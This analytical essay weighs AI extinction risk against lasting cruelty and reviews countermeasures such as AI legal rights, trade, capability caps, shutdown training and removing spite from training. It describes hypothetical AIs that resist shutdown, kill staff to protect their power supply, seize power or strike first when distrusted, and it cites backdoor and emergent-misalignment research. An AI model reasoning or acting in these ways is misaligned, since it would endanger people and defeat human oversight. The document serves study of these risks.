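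RAND's and Greenblatt's conclusions seem to conflict because they consider different situations. RAND's scenarios begin in a world where people can still isolate themselves and rebuild, so extinction requires something to seek out the last survivors. Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk to a side effect. In his worst cases, the AIs' industry boils the oceans or takes the planet apart, which leaves survivors nowhere to go. The AIs could do this without caring whether people live. Nobody has shown that industry on that scale is possible any time soon, but RAND's three scenarios don't test that possibility.

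The Existential Risk Observatory similarly objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three familiar threats. Its main objection is that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. This makes extinction easier than RAND suggests, but the AI would still need a motive, which it may not have.

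Before a takeover, then, extinction probably requires an AI or a person that aims at it. After one, indifference may be enough.

### Making an estimate

The following procedure keeps the motives separate.

1. State what has to happen first, such as a takeover, and how many years the estimate covers.
2. Divide the possible cases by the AI's attitude once it is secure. It may care enough to spare people, be indifferent to them, or be terminally hostile. The cases mustn't overlap, and their chances should add up to 100%.
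3. For each case, estimate how many people would die while the AI is still winning control. This depends on how strong the AI is, whether it needs people's work, and whether it can tell a threat from a bystander. A weaker AI may kill more people, because it has more to fear from the ones it leaves alive.
4. Estimate how many would die afterwards. For an indifferent AI, this depends on how much of the Earth it uses. For a hostile AI, it depends on whom the hostility covers.
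5. Multiply each result by the chance of its case, add them up, and then change the numbers you trust least.

Here is an example with invented figures. The third and fourth columns combine the deaths from steps 3 and 4.

| Attitude once secure | Chance | Everyone dies | Share who die otherwise | Adds to extinction risk | Adds to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares enough to spare people | 60% | 5% | 20% | 3% | 14% |
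| Indifferent | 30% | 60% | 50% | 18% | 24% |
| Terminally hostile | 10% | 70% | 60% | 7% | 9% |
| Total | 100% | | | 28% | 47% |

Now suppose terminal hostility is twice as likely, at 20%. If the extra 10 points come from the indifferent cases, extinction rises only from 28% to 29%, because an indifferent AI with all the power is nearly as deadly as a hostile one. If they come from the cases in which the AI cares, extinction rises to about 35%. With these figures, the number of deaths depends much more on whether the AI cares about people than on whether it hates them. (An AI that wants suffering could keep people alive for it, so a low toll isn't always good news.)

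Estimating who would die means applying steps 3 and 4 to each group separately. A chip engineer is in more danger than a shepherd while the AI still worries about rivals. Once it is secure, an indifferent AI will treat the two alike, and the shepherd's survival will depend on how the AI wants to use the pasture. A vengeful AI might still pursue the engineer for helping to build its off-switch.

The easiest mistake is to compare figures that assume different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Greenblatt's 25% applies only if AIs take over, so Hubinger's lower figure is not necessarily more hopeful. If extinction can come only from a takeover and Greenblatt's figure is right, Hubinger's implies a chance of takeover above 40%.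 That chance would be even higher if some of the extinctions take longer than a decade, since Greenblatt's figure covers 300 years.

Estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, are even harder to compare. One reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* asked whether the term meant unaligned AI, everyone's death or bad outcomes in general. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton puts his own figure at 10% to 20%, but said anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

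Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion causes mass death, which includes a 15% chance that it causes extinction. Adding the two would count the extinction cases twice. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment as if they were independent. They also insist that even a disaster that killed billions wouldn't be extinction. Anyone who forecasts extinction has to explain why every group of survivors would die too.

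## How to judge the risk of lasting cruelty

An AI that wants people to suffer needs to keep them alive, unlike one that wants them gone. It would have to feed its captives, treat their illnesses and stop them from killing themselves. If it could slow their ageing, it would also have a reason to do that.

An AI could also make survivors miserable without wanting them to suffer. It might need their labour, or keep them in a bare camp because that takes the fewest guards. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives slavery as a historical example. Slaveholders mostly didn't aim to cause suffering, but they allowed it because they gave their victims so little moral consideration. One way to distinguish indifference from cruelty would be to offer the survivors free painkillers. An indifferent AI should accept them as long as they don't interfere with the work, whereas an AI that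 wants the pain would refuse them.

An AI might want people to suffer because it values suffering in general (sadism) or because it blames them for some wrong (retribution). Both are forms of terminal hostility. It might also be carrying out a threat to make people suffer unless someone gave it what it wanted. This is instrumental hostility, although the victims might not notice any difference.

### Sadism

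Buhler (2025) argues in *Understanding Sadism* that some people genuinely prefer more suffering, at least under some conditions, though others who look cruel may be after something else. DiGiovanni points out that human sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation. People who want others to suffer may therefore be unusually eager to gain power and unusually good at it. A language model might pick up this combination as a persona, rather than inherit it through genes, if the traits also occur together in the text it learns from.

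Most goals an AI could have are unrelated to suffering, so a random fault in its goals is unlikely to make it cruel. DiGiovanni sees a greater risk of cruelty in a *near miss*, where developers almost succeed in giving an AI good values but a single error, like the flipped sign in OpenAI's 2019 experiment, makes it increase the suffering it was meant to reduce.

A near miss can also cause misery without producing a sadistic AI. DiGiovanni describes an AI that cares about other minds but has a flawed idea of happiness, and so creates as many miserable minds as it can. That AI isn't terminally hostile, because it mistakes their misery for happiness. Its victims would be no better off than those of a sadistic AI, but people might be able to correct the mistake if the AI wanted to get happiness right.

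### Retribution

Far more people want wrongdoers to suffer than want suffering in general. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that asked people in six countries whether we should create a hell for evil people if none existed. The essay counts only respondents who agreed, who also said elsewhere that the worst people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and who thought at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved this. They made up 11% to 14% of the sample in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

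These figures probably overstate how many people would act on such a wish. The questions were abstract, the online samples weren't representative, and many people contradicted themselves. Only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents met the criteria for inclusion. Still, the wish seems common enough that an AI could learn it from people or end up serving someone who has it.

The essay suggests that the worst futures may come from an AI that faithfully obeys a fanatic. The fanatic would be terminally hostile, while the AI would be only instrumentally hostile. The essay also imagines an AI so eager to please that it builds a hell for a religious user who never asked for one, to make the user's beliefs come true. This is very speculative, but it shows that lasting cruelty doesn't require an AI with any ill will.

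In principle, retribution has limits that sadism lacks. A retributive AI should leave innocent people alone, and it may consider a punishment complete after a set time, such as ten years. But either limit could fail. Fanatics often condemn everyone who disagrees with them, and an AI might likewise blame the engineers who built its off-switch, then the voters who demanded one, and finally everyone who felt safer because of it. It would also have no reason to stop punishing them if it thought that no punishment could be enough.

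### Threats that fail

An AI that takes no interest in suffering may still threaten to cause it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. If Bob believes her, he is better off paying. But once he has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing from him.

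She might press it anyway to influence other people. If she plans to make the same demand of five others, and pressing the button makes each of them 20 percentage points more likely to pay, then pressing it gains her an expected 5 × 0.2 × $1,000 = $1,000, twice the $500 it costs. Retaliation could change this. If Bob also has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, and he is certain to use it in response, pressing hers costs her $2,500 in total, which is more than the reputation is worth.

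Alice might also have committed herself in advance, for example by programming a machine to press the button unless Bob paid by noon. If Bob had already committed himself never to pay, the machine would press the button even though neither of them wanted that.

An AI could use cruelty to extort someone other than the victim. It could torture citizens to put pressure on their government, or torture whoever another AI cares about to put pressure on that AI. This kind of threat would work poorly on an AI that doesn't care about people. People could therefore be in danger because a powerful AI values their welfare, if a rival wants something from it.

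According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, threateners will probably choose the target they think is most likely to give in. They also have less to fear if the threat harms something that only one party values. If several powerful parties care about the same people, they may join forces against anyone who threatens those people. Beings that few others care about, such as the digital minds of a small community, would lack that protection.

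Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that threats may be hard to prevent, and that the future could end up worse than nothing if agents carry some of them out. But the agents making the threats would usually prefer not to carry them out, so unlike a sadist, they have a reason to look for alternatives.

The table compares the three motives.

| Motive | Who suffers | Would the AI accept free painkillers for them? | What would end the suffering |
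|---|---|---|---|
| Sadism | Anyone who can suffer and whom the AI can reach | No | The AI loses its power or its taste for suffering |
| Retribution | Those it blames | Only for people it doesn't blame | It considers the punishment complete, or learns that they are innocent |
| A failed threat | People whom the target cares about | Only if others would still believe they were in pain | The target gives in, or there is nobody left to impress |

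The last entry has an important exception. If an AI has committed itself to inflicting suffering for a thousand years, it could continue long after the other side has ceased to exist and the threat has lost its purpose.

### Living people or any mind that can suffer

An AI that is hostile only to the people now alive can cause only a limited amount of suffering. If all eight billion of them suffered for another 80 years, the total would be 640 billion years of suffering. That would be worse than anything in human history, but it would end when the last of them died, which would take longer if the AI extended their lives.

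An AI with a general taste for suffering would have a reason to create new victims. It could breed people or animals, or run digital minds, though philosophers dispute whether digital minds can suffer. A trillion minds suffering for a million years would make the total more than a million times larger. Hostility becomes an s-risk at that scale. In DiGiovanni's account, an AI could cause that much suffering once it was too powerful for anyone to interfere with, and it would tend to keep its goals as it spread into space.

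An investigator would want to know whether the AI hates humans or values pain. An AI that hates humans would prefer fewer of them, while one that values pain would want as many victims as its resources allowed, human or not. Retribution falls between the two. An AI that wants to punish one engineer has no reason to create other victims, but it might copy the engineer if it thought one lifetime of punishment was too short.

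### What the Center on Long-Term Risk studies

The Center on Long-Term Risk, the charity that studies how cruelty could emerge in language models, first concentrated on conflicts between advanced AIs. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposed looking for traits in present models that would make a more powerful AI likely to start or escalate such a conflict. These traits include spite, vengefulness, a tendency to make large threats, and *punitiveness*, which means punishing wrongdoers out of all proportion. A taste for risk is also on the list, because a fight has a less certain outcome than a deal. Some of the dangers are missing skills, since an AI that can't recognise a deal that would benefit both sides may end up in a conflict it didn't want.

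Taylor counts something as a preference only if the AI acts on it in many different situations, including ones unlike its training. To see whether a test measures a lasting trait, researchers can check whether it agrees with other tests of the same trait, whether rewording the questions changes the result, and how well it predicts behaviour in a new setting. They can't check how well it predicts behaviour in a real conflict between powerful AIs, though that check matters most. Taylor was uncertain whether findings from present models would carry over to such AIs, and expected the work to be valuable mainly for the skills researchers would gain from it.

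One project in the agenda trained models to be spiteful in simple games, or on behalf of a spiteful user, to see whether they would then be spiteful elsewhere. Another studied models that misbehave only when they see a trigger phrase, to find out whether training without the phrase could make that misbehaviour less harmful. If so, developers might be able to remove the cruellest tendencies from an AI they couldn't fully align.

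The Center on Long-Term Risk's newer *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives more attention than the charity's earlier agenda to how harmful traits arise and how to steer them. It also covers motives for causing suffering outside conflict, especially spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. The earlier agenda was about conflicts, so it missed the case of a sadistic AI with no rivals. If an AI is going to be misaligned, the charity would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious, because a malicious AI could bring about something much worse than the loss of everything valuable.

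So far, the published results concern malicious behaviour in general more than cruelty. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers helped discover emergent misalignment and later found that it can occur even when the training examples contain no misbehaviour. They also investigated whether models become spiteful after training on zero-sum games, but hadn't published the results by the time of the review. A clear result would be better evidence about terminal hostility than most existing experiments.

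### Whether less sadism would mean less suffering

In a forum post on sadism and s-risks, Buhler agrees that the world would contain less suffering if sadists had less power and nothing else changed, but doubts that anyone can reduce sadism without changing something else.

Buhler thinks it very unlikely that any agent would create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism, so drawing attention to the possibility could do more to spread the idea than to prevent the suffering. This concern is fairly concrete for language models, because warnings about sadistic AI may end up in their training text. When Tice and colleagues added documents about misaligned AIs to a model's training text, the model behaved worse in the situations those documents described, though their tests didn't cover cruelty.

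Another objection is that a world with less sadism might contain more surviving agents, and so more potential for conflict. Suppose a policy cuts the chance that a sadistic AI takes over from 2% to 1%, and that several rival AIs survive in the 1% of cases where it prevents a takeover. If one in ten of those cases ends with an AI torturing people to carry out a threat, the policy removes 1 percentage point of risk and adds 0.1. It would backfire only if that torture were more than ten times as bad as what the sadistic AI would have done. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the objection holds only if conflict is very likely or very destructive.

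Buhler also argues that people might want to reduce sadism without reducing spite, since an agent that never retaliates invites bullying. In humans the two traits tend to occur together, which may make them hard to separate. Finally, a policy might have harmful effects that nobody has thought of. That is true of any attempt to influence the distant future, so it is a reason for caution about all such policies more than an objection to reducing sadism in particular.

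### Comparing cruelty with extinction

Lasting cruelty could be a greater risk than extinction even if it is much less likely, provided it would be bad enough. The illustration below assumes that misaligned AIs have taken over, and uses Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction in that case. The 1% chance of lasting cruelty is invented. Extinction counts as 1 unit of harm, and each outcome's expected harm is its harm multiplied by its probability.

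| How many times as bad as extinction cruelty would be | Expected harm from cruelty | Expected harm from extinction | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | Extinction |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Extinction |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Equal |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.25 | Cruelty |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.25 | Cruelty |

The ranking flips when cruelty is 25 times as bad as extinction, because extinction is 25 times as likely. If the chance of cruelty were 0.1%, cruelty would have to be 250 times as bad to flip the ranking, and at 0.01% it would have to be 2,500 times as bad.

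How bad cruelty would be depends partly on the number of victims. Someone might count extinction as the deaths of everyone now alive, and think a life of torment is ten times as bad as a death. If the AI torments only those people, cruelty is ten times as bad as extinction, so extinction is still the greater risk if it is more than ten times as likely. If the AI also creates two more victims for each of them, cruelty is 30 times as bad, and it becomes the greater risk unless extinction is at least 30 times as likely.

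The comparison also depends on whether we count the good lives that extinction would prevent. Suppose their loss adds 99 units to the badness of extinction, for a total of 100. Lasting cruelty would prevent the same lives, so it also gets 99 more units. With three victims for every person now alive, cruelty then counts as 30 + 99 = 129 units, only 1.29 times as bad as extinction. Cruelty would become the greater risk only if the AI had about 240 victims for every person now alive.

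Moral views differ on this point. DiGiovanni describes the *Asymmetry*, on which it is bad to create a miserable life but at best neutral to create a happy one. Someone who accepts it would leave out the 99 units, while a classical utilitarian, who adds up all happiness and suffering, would include them. Some views give absolute priority to preventing the worst suffering, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting cruelty would outweigh certain extinction. Many people consider this a reason to reject such views.

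DiGiovanni also argues that people who are unsure which moral view is right should give s-risks a lot of attention, because most views agree that severe suffering is bad but disagree about what is good. That is a reason to give cruelty some weight, but we can't tell from it how much, because most views also agree that killing everyone is bad.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics can reasonably say that 1% is far too high. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours guesses in *‘S-risks’* that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, and DiGiovanni says the same of the worst s-risks. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep people alive for any purpose (*So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

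There are good reasons for these low estimates. Few agents gain anything from others' suffering, and an AI that slightly values suffering may never devote resources to causing it, just as an AI that slightly likes people may never devote resources to sparing them. Tormenting people also takes continued effort, unlike killing them. On the other hand, 80,000 Hours points out that advanced technology would make it easier to create suffering deliberately. It also cites factory farming and slavery as precedents. These show that societies can tolerate enormous suffering for profit, but they are weak evidence that an AI would want suffering for its own sake.

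The calculation already accounts for a low probability, so that alone doesn't settle the comparison. A critic who thinks the chance is 0.01% is in effect claiming that cruelty would be less than 2,500 times as bad as extinction. That may well be true if the victims are the people now alive, but it is much harder to defend if the AI can create trillions more.

The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people in the world work on s-risks, and says this neglect makes it hard to know how likely those risks are. The Center on Long-Term Risk admits that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely. If the chance of lasting cruelty could be anything from 0.001% to 1%, cruelty might need to be only 25 times as bad as extinction to be the greater risk, or it might need to be 25,000 times as bad. Someone who thinks it would be 500 times as bad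 can't say which risk is greater. Greenblatt's 25% is also a rough guess, but doubling or halving it would only double or halve the threshold.

When the numbers are this uncertain, analysts can reach any answer by imagining more victims. They can help prevent this by deciding how bad the outcome would be before estimating its probability, and by publishing the whole range of results instead of one figure for probability times severity. They can also say in advance which findings would change the estimate. It should rise if a model repeatedly gave up something it wanted in order to cause pain, in unfamiliar situations where it had no rival to beat and wasn't playing a villain. It should fall if models trained in hostile competition turned down the chance to hurt a defeated opponent, even when hurting it would have had no downside for them.

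## How to choose countermeasures for each kind of hostility

People can try to counter instrumental hostility by removing the AI's reason to attack, but they mostly have to counter terminal hostility earlier, during training. A remedy for one kind can make the other more dangerous.

### Giving an AI something to lose

The law treats an AI as its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it, and courts and police would side with the developer if it resisted. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this legal status gives a misaligned AI of roughly human-level power a strong reason to attack. They model the conflict as a game in which each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. In each pair of payoffs, the AI's is listed first.

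| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI and the humans each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

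Salib and Goldstein consider an obvious remedy, a law against deleting AIs, too fragile. Humans could still make the AI work for them, though they would have to treat it better. In their example, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 of the 5,000 that humans could take from an AI that didn't resist, and the humans keep 3,500. Both sides prefer this to their alternatives, since the AI expects 1,000 from war and the humans would get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone. If the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split could satisfy both sides. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law later, because treating the AI better leaves less for them.

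Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and trading continues until one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than a successful surprise attack would bring.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
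|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now the best outcome for both sides, but each should still attack if it expects the other to. A contract not to fight wouldn't solve this, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it, but courts can enforce small trades one at a time. Salib and Goldstein also want to grant the rights early, because sharing the gains with an AI too weak to demand them is a convincing sign of peaceful intentions.

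The more trade the AI expects, the less it needs to trust humans not to attack. Given the payoffs in the table, an AI that expects 1,667 trades should attack unless it is 99.9% sure that humans won't. With 2,000 trades it needs to be only 50% sure, and with 3,334 about 17%.

For trade to keep the peace, the AI must also care about the distant future. If each trade were worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, even endless trading would be worth only 3,000 to it, and it would do better to attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest that when later trades count for less, more trades are usually enough to keep the peace, but in this example no number would be. The problem is smaller if the two sides trade thousands of times a day, because little time passes between trades.

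### Where the game is too simple

The game that predicts war has only two players and one round. A real AI would deal with many companies and governments, and it would need to trust every one that could destroy it. If there are ten of them, and each has a 95% chance of respecting its rights, the chance that all ten do is only 60%. A 60% chance is enough for an AI that expects 2,000 trades, but one that expects 1,700 would need a 91% chance.

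Humans and AIs will also have dealt with each other for years before either side could launch such an attack. If the AI relied on people to repair its data centres, a surprise attack might be worth only 2,500 to it, less than the 3,000 it gets from peace. If people relied on the AI just as heavily, neither side would gain by attacking first, even without new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that different payoffs would produce a different game, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. War may therefore be less likely by default than their model implies, although trade could still reduce the risk further.

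Trade also protects people only while they have something to sell. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, because that would free its computing power for more valuable tasks. But if it were short of electricity, people would be competing with it for what it needed most. Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve.

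Finally, an AI could use its earnings to become so powerful that war no longer carried any risk for it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. They would forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and they might require it to report how it used its computing power. It would have no general right to privacy or to copy itself. Fines could enforce these duties, because the AI would own property it could lose.

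*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger rights, including inalienable ownership of the AI's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and of the computing resources it needs to exist. It argues that a superintelligence would stay loyal to this arrangement partly because the arrangement would also protect it from other AIs. But inalienable ownership could stop people from correcting an AI whose motives they had misjudged. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the related worry that AI rights would outlaw an off-switch. It points out that legal systems routinely resolve conflicts between human rights, so they could also weigh an AI's rights against human safety, though in an emergency they would have to do so very quickly.

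### Measuring and capping capabilities

Several of Goldstein's proposals aim to make bargaining easier. War games and better tests of the abilities that matter in war would help humans and AIs agree on who would win. It would also help to study how AIs work internally and to build AIs that analyse evidence in a similar way to people.

Goldstein would also limit how fast AI capabilities grow and stop AIs from improving other AIs. In the earlier example of an eleven-year dispute, humans expected 4.4 from war and at most 3.8 from peace. If a cap had held the AI's later chance of winning at 80% instead of 90%, peace could have been worth up to 4.6 to humans, and they would have lost their reason to attack. Both sides would need to be able to verify the cap, which is another argument against giving AIs a general right to privacy.

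To keep a war limited, Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, and separating civilian AIs from military ones. Borrowing from the physicist Leo Szilard, he also suggests publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster. If an AI destroyed a city, it would lose the paired cluster. This could restrain an AI that wanted to keep the cluster, but not one that valued destroying the city more.

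He also proposes building AIs with many different designs, so that they find it harder to act together. That might prevent a joint attack, but it could also make it harder to reach a peace deal that binds them all.

### Training an AI to accept shutdown

Training an AI not to mind being switched off could avoid the difficult bargain over an off-switch. Such an AI would lose nothing by accepting the switch. If the AI at the power station were trained this way, it would have no reason to kill the staff who could cut its electricity.

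Such training has to work against the AI's other goals, most of which give it a reason to keep running. It could also go too far and make the AI want to be off, in which case it might threaten people until they shut it down. The experiments with stories about well-behaved AIs are mildly encouraging, since some of the bad options the small models learned to avoid involved escaping shutdown.

If an AI were trained to accept shutdown and the training held, people could stop it whatever its motive. But a terminally hostile AI would be harder to train this way, because it can't hurt anyone while it is off.

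### Keeping spite out of training

Macé and colleagues propose changes to training that might stop an AI from becoming spiteful even if its developers fail to align it. The simplest is to select AIs for their own results rather than their rank, so that sabotaging a rival no longer helps an AI get selected, as it does in Oesterheld's tournament.

Macé and colleagues would also replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills but don't reward harm. Suppose two AIs negotiate over several goods, and one can choose between a deal worth 6 points to each and another worth 5 to itself and 1 to its partner. An AI with a weight below −0.2 on its partner's points would choose the second deal out of spite and score lower. The task still requires planning and predicting the other side. Developers could also reward an AI directly for helping others. Macé and colleagues would keep zero-sum competition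 in *debate*, a safety method in which AIs argue against each other, because the method may need it.

For AIs that learn from people, developers could filter out examples of revenge and tell the people who provide examples how to behave in a dispute. Adding examples of restraint may work better than filtering, as adding examples of good behaviour did in the pretraining experiments, though those experiments didn't test for spite.

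Developers can also search for inputs that bring out spite, then penalise the AI when it responds spitefully. For example, they could let it beat an opponent that had cheated it, then offer it a chance to hurt the loser when doing so would gain it nothing. But the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that naive training for good behaviour could just make bad behaviour harder to detect. Developers should therefore keep some of the inputs out of training and use them as tests.

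### Why these changes might fail or backfire

Macé and colleagues aren't confident that anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned AI. If early training has lasting effects, developers would have to predict which motives it produces and how those motives turn into the AI's final goal. If only the final objective matters, choosing a less hostile one might help, but not if training tends to produce AIs that fake good behaviour. Developers may also refuse changes that make their AIs less competitive.

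A less spiteful AI could be easier to exploit. In the earlier game over ten points, spite earned an AI four points instead of one. If an AI that shared human values lost its spite, a misaligned rival could offer it only one point, and people would lose out as a result.

Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small. The rival would have to learn about the change and respond to it, but it may know little about the AI's preferences or may have already committed to a strategy. They also expect the changes to matter most when alignment has failed, and in that case the AI isn't bargaining on humanity's behalf. They consider reducing spite only "moderately more likely" to help than to harm. Developers could reduce the danger further by teaching the AI to reject unfair offers as a policy, without wanting the other side to suffer.

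### When the remedy doesn't fit the motive

The indifferent AI killed the staff at the power station to protect its electricity, so preventing their deaths would have required giving it a safer supply, making it willing to lose power, or teaching it to care about the staff. Removing spite wouldn't have helped, because the AI had none.

Reassurance has the opposite limitation, because it does nothing about a wish to see people dead. Trade can help if the spite is weak. The table adds spite to Salib and Goldstein's game by subtracting *s* times the humans' payoff from the AI's payoff.

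| s | Trades before peace is worth more to the AI than a surprise attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,667 |
| 0.5 | 3,334 |
| 0.9 | 16,667 |
| 1 or more | Peace is never worth more |

When *s* is 1, each trade benefits people as much as it benefits the AI, so the AI counts it as worthless. It might still trade to get computing power or money for an attack, in which case the trade would help it attack.

Treating a defensive AI as if it hated people is also dangerous. Suppose an AI expects 2,000 trades and thinks there is a 70% chance that humans will keep the peace. Trading is worth 4,200 to it and attacking 3,800, so it trades. Then a government announces that the AI is irredeemably hostile and prepares to destroy it. If the AI now puts the chance of peace at 40%, trading is worth 2,400 and attacking 2,600. It therefore attacks first, which seems to confirm the government's claim that it was irredeemably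 hostile.

### The dispute over how people treat AIs

A 2026 dispute about whether AIs deserve kindness touched on whether unkindness could make them hostile. Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models (Business Standard, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, 2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, objects to the thinking behind such protections. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that an AI trained to think it may be conscious will act as if it has rights and may be impossible to control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) covers his later criticism of Anthropic's approach.

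Suleyman describes a possible path to instrumental hostility, since an AI that believes it has a right to keep running has one more reason to resist shutdown. The danger is plausible, but it comes mainly from what the AI learns about itself. Developers can adopt a rule against abusive users without teaching the AI that it is conscious. Salib and Goldstein's case for contracts also doesn't depend on AI being conscious, although Suleyman opposes AI rights more generally.

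Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, compares the exploitation of AIs to colonialism and suggests that attending to their needs could make the future better for people too. The comparison doesn't establish that mistreated AIs would become hostile. Goldstein thinks that if people persistently treat AIs as low in status and unworthy of moral consideration, negotiations with them are more likely to resemble the worst ethnic conflicts. Better treatment might therefore make a deal easier to reach, but there is little evidence that it would prevent spite.

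### Choosing when the motive is unknown

Suppose a deal would lower the chance of an attack by 10 percentage points if the AI is instrumentally hostile, but raise it by 30 points if the AI is terminally hostile. The deal reduces the overall risk only if the chance of terminal hostility is below 25%. If people left out of the deal everything that would be useful in an attack, it might raise the risk by only 5 points if the AI is terminally hostile. The deal would then be worth offering if the chance of terminal hostility was below 67%.

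The table therefore favours measures that help against both kinds of hostility, or that people can reverse if they have misjudged the motive.

| Measure | If the hostility is instrumental | If it is terminal | While the motive is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the AI off during an attack | Stops the attack | Stops the attack | Do it if you can |
| Keep the AI away from weapons and vital systems | Makes an attack less likely to succeed, but may look like preparation for war | Limits the harm | Do it early, and explain what would end the restrictions |
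| Measure and cap capabilities | Makes a deal easier to reach | Limits the harm | Do it, and let both sides verify the cap |
| Train the AI to accept shutdown | Removes a common reason to attack | Lets people stop it, if the training holds | Do it before release, and keep other safeguards |
| Remove rewards for spite from training | Leaves other reasons to attack in place | May stop the preference from forming | Do it for every new model, and check whether rivals can exploit the result |
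| Promise to store the AI instead of deleting it | May remove its fear | Leaves the motive intact | Offer it, and see whether the aggression stops |
| Trade in small steps | Makes peace worth more | May help to pay for an attack | Trade only things of little use in an attack |
| Grant lasting property rights | May secure a long peace | Gives the AI resources that are hard to take back | Wait until terminal hostility looks very unlikely |
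| Threaten to destroy the AI | May provoke a first strike | May deter weak spite, but not strong spite | Keep the means to do it, and promise not to use them first |
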